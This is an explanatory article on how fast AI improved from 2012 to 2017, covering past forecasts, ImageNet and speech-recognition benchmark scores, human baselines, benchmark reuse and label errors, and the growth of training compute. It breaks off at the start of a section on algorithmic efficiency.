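# How fast AI advanced in the mid-2010s, and how researchers revised their expectations

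## What had AI achieved by 2012, and what was expected of it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to do things people do by thinking or perceiving, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. Between 2012 and 2017, AI systems improved quickly at labelling photographs, transcribing speech, translating text and playing games, largely through deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Several researchers said these results came sooner than they had expected. Checking that claim requires knowing what people expected beforehand, but few forecasts with dates had been published by 2012. Researchers also remembered a long history of failed predictions.

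### Neural networks and benchmarks

A conventional program follows steps that a programmer has written out. This works well for payroll but badly for tasks people do by intuition, such as recognising a cat. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* explains that people cannot turn their intuitive knowledge into a clear sequence of instructions, but that a computer can often acquire it from examples, an approach called machine learning.

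A neural network is a machine learning system built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds them up and passes on the total. In many networks, a unit passes on zero if the total is negative. For example, if a unit receives 2 and 3, with weights of 0.5 and −1, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, so the unit passes on 0. If the second weight changes to −0.2, the total becomes 0.4 and the unit passes that on. In a network that labels images, the first layer receives the colour values of the pixels and the last layer gives a probability for each possible label.

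Training a network means finding good weights. They usually start out random, so the first outputs are useless. The training software runs a batch of labelled examples through the network and measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels. An algorithm called backpropagation then works from the last layer back to the first, calculating for each weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. The software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with the next batch. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* notes that accuracy builds up only over thousands, millions or even trillions of examples.

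In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012, reissued in 2017), Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described a network with 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers. Training it on 1.2 million photographs took five to six days on two graphics chips.

A network that large can fit its training examples closely and still fail on new ones, so researchers score systems on separate test examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of such test tasks, which makes a score from 2012 comparable with one from 2015. The best-known benchmark of the period came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million photographs labelled by people. Its annual contest used 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training and 150,000 for testing. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a system's five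 best guesses. Five random guesses would miss 99.5% of the time. A benchmark measures only the task it contains, and a system that labels a photograph correctly may be unable to locate the object in it.

### What systems could do around 2012

In vision, simple problems were close to solved. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that the best error rate on a standard set of handwritten digits was below 0.3%, which approached human performance. Ordinary photographs were much harder. The neural network from Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, but the next-best entry had a top-5 error of 26.2%, meaning that all five of its guesses were wrong for about one photograph in four. At the time, most vision researchers designed by hand the features a program should look for, such as particular patterns of edges.

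Speech recognition worked but made frequent mistakes. Common systems got 20–25% of words wrong, according to Language Magazine's *Rashid Demonstrates Interpretation*. Slides from Microsoft (2013) describe more than ten years without improvement across the research community, then a drop in the error rate from about 23% to under 15% with deep networks. Microsoft was reporting on its own system, but Owano (2012), an outside journalist, also described years of little progress in *Microsoft wins applause for tone-preserving translation*, and mentioned the jokes people told about the errors of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Researchers had used neural networks for speech for over two decades, but Deng (2016), in *From Speech Recognition to Language and Multimodal Processing*, dates their first significant impact on the field to 2010.

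A talk in Tianjin in October 2012 prompted Owano's article. Rick Rashid, Microsoft's chief research officer, spoke in English while software produced spoken Chinese in an imitation of his voice. The Microsoft slides give an error rate under 7% for the recognition step in that talk, but this figure covers only one speaker on one occasion. Rashid warned that both the English transcript and the Chinese translation were likely to contain errors, and that the results could be funny. Machine translation in 2012 could usually convey what a text was about, but it could not replace a translator.

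In 2012, even the strongest programs still needed a head start of several stones to beat a top professional at Go, the East Asian board game in which two players compete to surround territory. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but a Go player has far more moves to choose from than a chess player, and programmers had no good formula for judging who was ahead in Go.

### Early optimism and what came after it

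Organised AI research dates from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser traced many famous predictions about AI to their original sources and read them in context. He wrote the review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that was trying to estimate when advanced AI might arrive. He concluded that some of the earliest researchers, though not all, thought human-level AI might need only a couple of decades of work.

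Some early AI researchers expected rapid progress. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Other famous examples are weaker than they look. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine reported that Minsky promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, other researchers accused the journalist of inventing quotations, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Muehlhauser also has doubts about Simon's much-repeated 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, because Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage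 in many jobs. But comparative advantage only determines which jobs it makes economic sense to leave to people, and people can have it even if machines are technically able to do everything. The historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) quotes another passage from 1960 in which Simon expected the technical means of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

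AI had doubters from the start. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a type of computer that did not yet exist. At the same event, after Minsky bet on what an existing IBM machine could eventually do, John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, only 27% expected adult human-level systems within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Muehlhauser thinks that a careful outsider of the 1960s, with a week or so to study the question, would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He concedes that he cannot know this, because he already knew the outcome when he read the arguments.

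Disappointing results led governments to cut funding. In 1966 a US government committee led by Pierce reported that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and American funding for translation research dried up. In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led the government to withdraw support from most university AI research. Popular histories call the years after 1974 the first "AI winter". Haigh disputes this, noting that the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding or confidence, so the few large laboratories that had depended on military grants may still have struggled. The growth is also consistent with Muehlhauser's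 finding that researchers had by then become wary of predicting human-level AI, since a field can grow while its members expect less of it.

A second boom came in the 1980s, around expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation said its systems for configuring computer orders saved it more than $40 million a year. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that by 1989 the company also had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few companies could afford. The market collapsed, and the US military gave up its flagship project for a self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987. Haigh describes a two-decade slump. Muehlhauser writes that the hype of the 1980s was mostly about commercial products with narrow uses. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three published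 individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992.

### The low standing of neural networks

Neural networks had a boom and a collapse of their own. When Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early network with a single layer, in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its own existence" (quoted in *RcTorch*, a 2022 paper on neural-network software). In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that such a network cannot compute some very simple functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Networks with more layers can compute it, but at the time nobody had a good way to train them. Neural networks were already in disrepute when Hinton began his graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, according to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications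 of the ACM.

Backpropagation revived interest in neural networks in the 1980s, but it also disappointed, because networks with many layers proved very difficult to train. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2017 that researchers had lacked enough labelled data and computing power, and had needed far more of both. Without them, many researchers concluded that the method itself was at fault. Jitendra Malik, a leading computer vision researcher, recalled the mood of the 1990s and 2000s in his introduction to the ImageNet paper, reissued in Communications of the ACM. He described a standing joke that the words "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's chances at NIPS, a conference that had grown up around the subject. Around 2012 the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision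 system.

Despite the neglect, networks were already winning some contests. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* disputes the claim that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" them before 2012, citing a 2011 competition in recognising traffic signs where a network did twice as well as humans. But traffic signs are a small and regular set of objects, so a vision researcher in 2011 could accept that result and still doubt that the method would work on ordinary photographs. The doubt was reasonable because, as Malik says, networks had not yet had much success on the benchmarks that his field cared about.

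### Forecasts and memories

Many people concluded from this history that AI arrives later than its enthusiasts predict. Muehlhauser advises against relying too heavily on that conclusion. He had 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI, and about 70% of them came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Such a sample is weak evidence of what most researchers believed.

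Most old predictions also give only one date, or none, and no degree of confidence. A forecast with probabilities is more informative. Suppose that in 2012 a researcher considers when software will transcribe a noisy dinner conversation as well as a person can, and writes down 10% by 2016, 50% by 2022 and 90% by 2040. On a graph with years along the bottom and probability up the side, these are three points on a rising curve. The researcher sees a 40% chance that it happens between 2016 and 2022, another 40% between 2022 and 2040, and 10% after 2040 or never. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, because long delays are easier to imagine than very early success.

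If the software arrives in 2015, it is early by this forecast, but the researcher was not necessarily wrong, having given an arrival about that early a one-in-ten chance. A single result rarely shows whether a forecaster is any good. Fifty such forecasts are a stricter test. About five of the fifty events should happen before their 10% dates, and if twenty do, the forecaster has been underestimating the pace of progress. Events that share a cause tend to come early or late together, though, which makes even fifty forecasts less informative than they seem. Machine learning researchers gave dates of this kind in the large 2016 survey. Levermore (2023), a later check of some of their answers, lists for each task the number of years at which the median expert put the chance at 10, 50 and 90%.

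Earlier forecasters occasionally came close to this format. In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", a range of about 1972 to 1989, provided that it happened within a century, which he thought more likely than not. By 1970 his estimate was around 1994, give or take ten years. He never said how likely the true date was to fall inside his ranges, but readers can see how far he moved them, which is unusual. Muehlhauser later found, in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, that long-range forecasts are often too vague to score and seldom state a degree of confidence.

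People's memories of what they expected are a different kind of evidence from forecasts written at the time. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky recalled that around 1970 he had been a realist who thought an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, and in 1967 Minsky had written "within a generation". The record doesn't show whether he changed his mind between 1967 and 1970 or later misremembered his views. People who know how something turned out tend to misremember what they expected, often believing they saw it coming. Someone describing a breakthrough may also have reasons to stress how unexpected it was.

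Malik's account of 2012 is one such memory. He writes that he was among those who doubted that neural networks could compete with hand-designed vision systems, and that he had told Hinton what evidence would convince the field. There is no particular reason to disbelieve him, and the rejection of LeCun's paper suggests that others shared his view. But he gives no date by which he thought networks might succeed and no probability, so nobody can calculate from his account how many years early the ImageNet result came.

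## How fast did measured performance improve between 2012 and 2017?

The results that changed minds in Malik's field have clear dates, unlike his own expectations. The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017 with nearly the same test, so its winning scores show how fast image recognition improved. Speech recognition has a similar series of scores, with more gaps. Translation and game playing also advanced a great deal, but their main results can't be compared from year to year.

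### The ImageNet scores

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the contest's organisers built the test. They gathered photographs from Flickr and search engines and paid online workers to check what each one showed. Every photograph had one official label, even if it contained several objects, so systems were allowed five guesses. A system shown a horse pulling a cart would then not lose a point for naming the horse first when the label was "cart". The organisers kept the test labels secret, and teams sent their guesses to a server that scored them. With 100,000 test photographs, luck had little effect on the scores. The 2014 winner had an error of 6.66%, and when the organisers recalculated it on random resamples of the photographs, 99.9% of the results fell between 6.40% and 6.92%.

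*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) extends the series to the last contest. The right-hand column of the table gives the lowest error on a harder task, where the system had to draw a box around the object as well as name it.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall from the year before | Error when also locating the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
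| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | 42.5% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | 34.2% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | 29.9% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | 25.3% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% | 9% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% | 6.2% |

Between 2012 and 2017 the error fell from 16.4% to 2.25%, a factor of about 7.3. That is about 2.87 halvings in 60 months, or one roughly every 21 months. Between 2010 and 2011 the error fell only from 28.2% to 25.8%, and at that pace a halving would take almost eight years.

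Someone in 2011 who assumed that the error would keep falling by 9% a year would have forecast about 15% for 2017, but the 2013 winner's error was already well below that. Someone who saw the 2012 result and assumed a 36% fall every year would have forecast just under 2% for 2017, slightly below the actual error. On this benchmark, then, progress sped up sharply in 2012 and roughly kept to the new pace afterwards. Both forecasts are hypothetical, and two results are weak evidence of a trend. The organisers also changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and 90 more in 2012, although they considered the scores comparable because the size of the task stayed the same. The data did not change from 2012 on.

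Progress was uneven around this average, with the error halving about every 14 months between 2013 and 2015 and about every three years between 2015 and 2017. Even record-setting researchers could misjudge what would work next. Early in 2015, a Microsoft team reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that a 30-layer network did clearly worse than a 14-layer one, and that they had therefore made their networks wider instead of deeper. They acknowledged that their way of adding layers might be at fault. In December, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), also at Microsoft, described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* networks of up to 152 layers that had won that year's contest with an error of 3.57%.

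Winning entries usually averaged the predictions of several networks. In early 2015 the Microsoft team's best single network had an error rate of 5.71%, and combining six networks reduced it to 4.94%. The contest scores therefore show what a team could achieve without the limits on computation per photograph that a company running a product would face.

Finding every object in a cluttered scene remained much harder than naming a single object. The organisers scored this task from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missed objects and false alarms. The winning score rose from 0.23 in 2013 to 0.73 in 2017, and part of the early gain came from extra training data.

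### The human score on ImageNet

The Microsoft team claimed that its 4.94% error rate was the first published result to beat people on ImageNet. *Batch Normalization* (2015) followed with 4.82%. The human error rate used for both comparisons, 5.1%, came from one person.

Russakovsky and colleagues had tested two people. The first practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test, picking five categories for each from an on-screen list of 1,000 that showed 13 example pictures per category. Each photograph took about a minute, but some breeds of dog and species of monkey took several. This person missed 5.1%, and GoogLeNet, the Google network that won in 2014, missed 6.8% of the same photographs. But 5.1% of 1,500 is only about 77 mistakes. Given sampling error, the person's true rate could be anywhere between about 4.0% and 6.2%, so the two results of 2015 are better described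 as ties.

The second person practised on only 100 photographs, then labelled 258 and missed 12.0%. Nearly half of those mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list. Software reached that level in 2013, when the winning entry's error was 11.7%. Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated a joint score for 204 photographs that both people had labelled, counting a photograph as correct if either person got it right. The joint error was 2.4%, which software matched only in 2017. This is a hard standard because the pair had ten guesses between them. The date of "human-level" performance therefore shifts by about four years depending on which human score is used, though the years are rough because the scores come from different groups of photographs.

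People and software also failed on different photographs. The first person made 37% of their mistakes by confusing closely related categories, such as similar animals (the test includes more than 120 kinds of dog), and another 24% by overlooking the correct category. GoogLeNet was good at dog breeds but did badly on small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand. Such objects accounted for 21% of its mistakes and none of the person's, so the software's advantage came largely from specialist knowledge that few people have or need. The Microsoft team also warned that its result did not mean machines had overtaken human vision in general. Its system still missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

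Russakovsky and colleagues predicted in September 2014 that people would soon need significant effort, expertise and time to beat the best systems. The results of early 2015 bore this out within five months. But "soon" is too vague to score, and the error was already falling so fast that the forecast was not bold.

### Speech recognition

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. If a speaker says "I think it was him" and the software writes "I think it is them", two of the five words are wrong and the rate is 40%.

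The best-studied test of speech recognition in ordinary conversation uses telephone recordings from two collections. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, while CallHome records friends and relatives talking about whatever they like, so its speech is more casual and harder to transcribe. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that the best error rate on Switchboard had fallen from 14% a few years earlier to 8.0%, then 6.6%, then 5.8%, and that a new IBM system reached 5.5%. The rate fell by a factor of about 2.5, much less than on ImageNet, but there was less room for improvement because careful human transcribers also disagree about 4 to 5% of the words.

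In October 2016, Microsoft announced that its speech recognition system had matched people at transcribing conversation. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported error rates of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. Until then, researchers had usually cited a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues could trace that number only to a "personal communication". They measured the rate themselves by adding the test recordings to the audio that a commercial firm transcribed for Microsoft every week, without saying that it was a test. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. This measures professionals doing their ordinary work, which is a reasonable standard for judging whether software could do the job.

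Saon and colleagues thought 5.9% seemed high and ran their own test. They had three transcribers work independently, each listening to the recordings several times, and a fourth, more senior transcriber check their transcripts. The best checked transcripts had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had an error rate of 5.5% on Switchboard, between the best checked transcript and the worst (5.6%), so whether it matched human performance depends on which transcriber it is compared with. On CallHome, where Saon and colleagues called human parity "a distant dream", the system's error rate was 10.3%, compared with 8.7% for the worst transcript before checking.

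They also found a flaw in the Switchboard test. Of its 40 speakers, 36 also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. The software was very good at memorising how particular people talk, so this gave it an advantage it would not have had with new callers. CallHome is therefore the better guide to how software would have handled unfamiliar voices in 2017, though it put the software at a disadvantage because almost none of the training data resembled it.

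Microsoft claimed parity again in 2017. Strategic Study India (2017), which republished a news article, says this required cutting the company's error rate by a further 12%. If that refers to the 5.8% on Switchboard, the new rate was about 5.1%, the same as that of IBM's best transcriber. The human error rate used as the standard had fallen by 0.8 percentage points in a few months because one team paid for more careful listening, and the software matched the new standard within the year.

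### Translation and Atari games

In 2012, machine translation systems typically translated a sentence in short phrases and then fitted the pieces together. In 2016 Google described a replacement that uses a neural network to translate the whole sentence. It breaks rare words into smaller pieces so that it can handle words it has not seen before. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the new system made roughly 60% fewer errors than the one it replaced on several popular language pairs, as judged by people who compared the translations side by side. On some test sets, it approached the accuracy of average bilingual translators.

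The 60% reduction cannot be turned into a yearly rate, because the comparison is between two of Google's own systems, and the older one may have been behind the best research of its day. Google also claimed only that its system approached human performance on some test sets, whereas Microsoft claimed that its speech system matched human performance.

Video games tested something different, because nobody gives the software the right answers. In 2013 researchers at DeepMind, a London AI company, described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular in the early 1980s. It saw only the pixels on the screen and the score. For each possible joystick move, a neural network estimates how many points the program can expect from then on. Write this estimate as Q(s, a), where s is the screen and a is the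 move. After the move, the program has gained r points and sees a new screen, s′. It can now make a better estimate:

r + γ × (the highest Q available on screen s′)

γ is slightly below 1, so that points earned later count for less. If the network valued a move at 10 points, the move earned 1 point, and the best move on the next screen has a value of 12, then with γ at 0.99 the better estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88. Training shifts the network's output from 10 towards 12.88. The program stores its past moves and trains on random samples of them, because successive screens are too alike for it to learn much from them.

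A backgammon program called TD-Gammon had already used a neural network to learn from a score about twenty years earlier, and the DeepMind team took it as their starting point. Their new step was to go straight from raw pixels to joystick moves, with no programmer deciding which parts of the screen mattered. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this a major achievement.

Progress differed widely from game to game. In Breakout the player scores within seconds, so a program making random moves soon has something to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge points are rare, and a program that explores at random hardly ever finds any. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) still counted Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye among the hardest Atari games. They got much better results by starting the program from positions that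 human players had reached, so that people had already done some of the exploring. According to *Learning to Play*, no paper reported success across 57 games until 2020. A 2012 forecast of when software would learn to play Atari games from the screen could therefore have been right with either 2013 or 2020, depending on how many games it covered.

### Reused tests and wrong labels

From 2012 to 2017 every ImageNet team worked on the same photographs. Reusing a test this way can inflate scores even without cheating, because researchers keep the designs that score well and drop the others. Some of the designs they keep will have scored well because of quirks in those photographs.

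Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar tested whether teams had merely been fitting the old photographs in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing systems on it. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but systems that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one, and by a larger margin. If teams had only been fitting the old photographs, the later improvements should have shrunk or vanished. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that the systems handled the difference poorly. The results support the improvement measured between 2012 and 2017, but suggest that the absolute scores, and therefore the comparison with people, were too flattering.

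The speech results show the same pattern. To rule out overfitting, Saon and colleagues also tested their software on four sets of recordings that researchers had not used for more than a decade. One version of the IBM software had an error rate of 7.2% on Switchboard and between 9.6% and 10.7% on the four older sets. The improvements to that version had cut its errors by 10% on Switchboard and by 8 to 12% on the older sets.

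ImageNet's labels are another weakness. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that about 0.3% of them were wrong, after finding five bad labels among 1,500 photographs. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked ImageNet's validation set, the photographs teams use to check their systems during development, and found about 12% of the labels incorrect. A third of the photographs fit more than one category, and 3.8% fit none. The two estimates come from different photographs, but the difference in method probably explains most of the gap. Russakovsky and colleagues inspected only the photographs that the person or GoogLeNet had got wrong, so they would have missed any bad label that both had included among their five guesses.

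If the labels in the secret test were similarly unreliable, an error of 2.25% seems almost implausibly low. With five guesses, a network can name both the object in the photograph and the mistaken label, which it can learn to predict if its training labels came from the same process. Some of the improvement after 2015, when only a few percentage points of error remained, may have come from learning such mistakes, but this is unlikely to explain much of the earlier fall from 16.4%. A system that had mainly learned the mistakes would do worse when scored against corrected labels, but Volkov and colleagues found that the accuracy of conventionally trained systems rises slightly, by up to 1.2%.

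ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), the page for the closing workshop, announced the 2017 contest as the last and turned to open problems such as vision for robots. Researchers kept using the benchmark long afterwards. Volkov and colleagues write that accuracy on ImageNet, now measured with one guess instead of five, is still the most commonly reported score in visual recognition.

### The first attempts to track the whole field

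Until 2017, anyone who wanted to know how fast AI as a whole was improving had to collect results like these from separate papers. Two projects then set out to gather them in one place. In June 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published an online notebook of benchmarks and scores. Peter Eckersley, one of its two original authors, announced it in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, where he asked what the ratio of hype to real progress was and listed game playing, reading comprehension, computer vision and writing computer programs among the areas covered. The data came from blog posts, specialist websites and review articles, and EFF staff searched research papers to fill the gaps. EFF wanted to learn which kinds of AI would soon need legal and political attention.

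Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), published later that year, tracked technical performance as well as activity such as conference attendance and investment in start-ups. It used some data from EFF and listed areas where software had approached or passed human performance. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* described both image and speech recognition as "approaching, if not surpassing, human-level performance". That was a fair summary of the Switchboard result but too generous for CallHome. Yoav Shoham, who helped lead the project, was more cautious about AI in general. ScienceBlog's *Artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* quotes him as saying that computers still lacked the common sense "of even a 5-year-old".

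The EFF notebook and the AI Index both depended on published benchmarks, and researchers tend to publish on problems where they are making progress. Skills that nobody had improved or knew how to score were likely to be missing, so a reader of the charts would tend to overestimate the pace of the field as a whole. Both projects also began after most of the fall in ImageNet error had happened, too late to help anyone forecast it. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who published his own short-term AI forecasts in early 2017, welcomed the projects as a sign that people were taking the measurement of progress more seriously, but thought much more work was needed. EFF did not update its notebook after 2017 and now marks it as archived. The AI Index became a regular series of reports.

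## What made progress faster in those years?

Researchers usually attribute the speed-up after 2012 to faster chips, larger datasets, better algorithms, and more money and people. These causes are hard to separate because money buys chips, and chips let researchers test more algorithms. The easiest to measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system.

### Algorithms and hardware before the speed-up

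Katja Grace, who later led the 2016 survey, studied how much of past progress in computing came from better algorithms and how much from better hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covered logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Where she could, she subtracted the improvement that faster machines would explain from the total. She concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware.

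Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades (a player rated 50 points above an opponent can expect to score about 57%). Roughly half of this gain came from better hardware, although the estimates were noisy. Some software for mixed integer programming, a type of optimisation problem, had doubled in speed every year on the same hardware.

Grace warned that such figures are probably optimistic, because people tend to measure and report on problems where progress is fast. Most improvements she found were gradual from year to year. In machine learning, gains in percentage accuracy had shrunk sharply over recent decades, though some vision tasks had lately improved faster. Her report gave little reason to expect a sudden change of pace across the field.

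### Graphics chips

Most of the work in training a neural network is multiplication, and many of the multiplications do not depend on one another. A graphics processor, or GPU, can do many of them at once because it was designed to draw video-game scenes, which requires the same arithmetic for millions of pixels. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used two gaming GPUs to train the network now called AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

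But the idea of training networks on GPUs dates back to at least 2005, according to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). By 2009 one team had used GPUs to train a network with 100 million adjustable numbers, more than the 60 million in AlexNet in 2012.

AlexNet's design was not very new either. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that it closely resembles LeNet, an older network for reading handwritten digits. The main additions were simpler units, which were easier to train, and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too much on any one. The textbook attributes the slow adoption of such networks partly to a lack of efficient tools, and says that what took several months to program in 2012 now takes a dozen lines of code. GPUs therefore removed only one obstacle. A team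 also needed a large labelled dataset, software that ran well on the chips, and enough faith in neural networks to try them.

### The growth of training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how much computation had gone into training well-known systems. OpenAI, an AI company, could calculate this for AlexNet from the design of the network:

1.2 million photographs × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

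The factor of 2 counts each multiplication and each addition separately, and the factor of 3 covers backpropagation as well as calculating the network's output. OpenAI also checked the result against the training time. Two chips running for 5.5 days at a third of their maximum speed would do almost the same number of operations.

Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, training compute grew by a factor of 300,000. OpenAI put the doubling time at 3.4 months. If compute had followed Moore's law, the tendency of chip density to double about every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold. In a later addendum, OpenAI found that the compute used to train AI systems had roughly kept pace with Moore's law from 1959 to 2012, and that the AI winters had made little difference to this trend.

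If better chips at the old pace account for a factor of seven, a factor of more than 40,000 remains to be explained. Specialised chips explain part of this, but OpenAI thought the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, each about five times as fast as the earlier ones. After that, new methods made even larger numbers useful. One was architecture search, in which software trains thousands of candidate networks to find a good design.

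The factor of 300,000 compares a Go program with an image classifier, so it says little about how much compute went into progress on any one task. OpenAI's estimates, which it considered accurate to within a factor of two or three, differ enormously between the systems of the period:

| System | Year | Training compute, relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Atari program | 2013 | 1/200 |
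| Microsoft's ImageNet winner (one network) | 2015 | 20 |
| Google's translation system | 2016 | 15,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 300,000 |

The winning error rate on ImageNet fell from 16.4% to 3.6% between 2012 and 2015, while the compute used for a single network grew about 20 times. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown nearly 3,000 times. The Atari program needed far less compute than AlexNet, so its advance must have come mainly from a new way of using neural networks. Growth in compute seems to explain much more of the progress in translation and Go.

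Sevilla and colleagues later estimated slower growth than OpenAI's original analysis had, using 123 systems instead of 15. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They saw no jump in 2012, and starting the fast period then instead of in 2010 barely changed the result. The fast growth was therefore probably under way before AlexNet made deep learning famous.

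The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. For the period between AlexNet and the end of 2017, the larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 6.2. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI had mixed two groups of systems. From late 2015, a few large companies, starting with DeepMind and its first version of AlphaGo, trained systems with roughly 100 times more compute than the existing trend. Fitting a single trend line to both groups makes steady growth look too fast, because the line includes this jump. Training compute for ordinary systems kept doubling every five to six months, while compute for the very large ones doubled only about every ten months after the jump.

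This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the very large systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that matched, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. The simpler alternative is a single trend that slowed after 2017.

### Data, money and people

The effect of larger datasets is harder to assess. OpenAI considered data too difficult to track, and Sevilla and colleagues left it for later work. ImageNet's labelled photographs were essential to the 2012 result, but the contest kept using the same ones, so more data can explain little of the later fall in error. Data probably mattered more in products. OpenAI notes that Google's production translation system trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data than the research version.

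Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, while investment through public offerings, mergers and acquisitions rose from $5 billion to $23 billion, according to figures cited in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The total grew about fivefold, far less than the compute used for the largest training runs, so a few projects must have taken a much bigger share of the money.

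Estimates of what those projects cost vary widely. OpenAI believed in 2018 that the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million to buy, and much less if the cost was spread over its useful life. Sevilla and colleagues cite what they call a rough estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero alone.

The effect of adding researchers is the hardest to measure. Grace pointed out that even when one person writes a chess program, nobody knows how many hours it took or how many of the ideas came from other people. Hernandez and Brown think rising investment was probably necessary to keep algorithms improving at the pace they observed. They compare this with chip-making, where sustaining Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

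### Better algorithms

Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, measured algorithmic progress by how much compute a newer network needs to match an older one. They trained later networks until each reached AlexNet's top-5 accuracy, which was 79.1% in their version.

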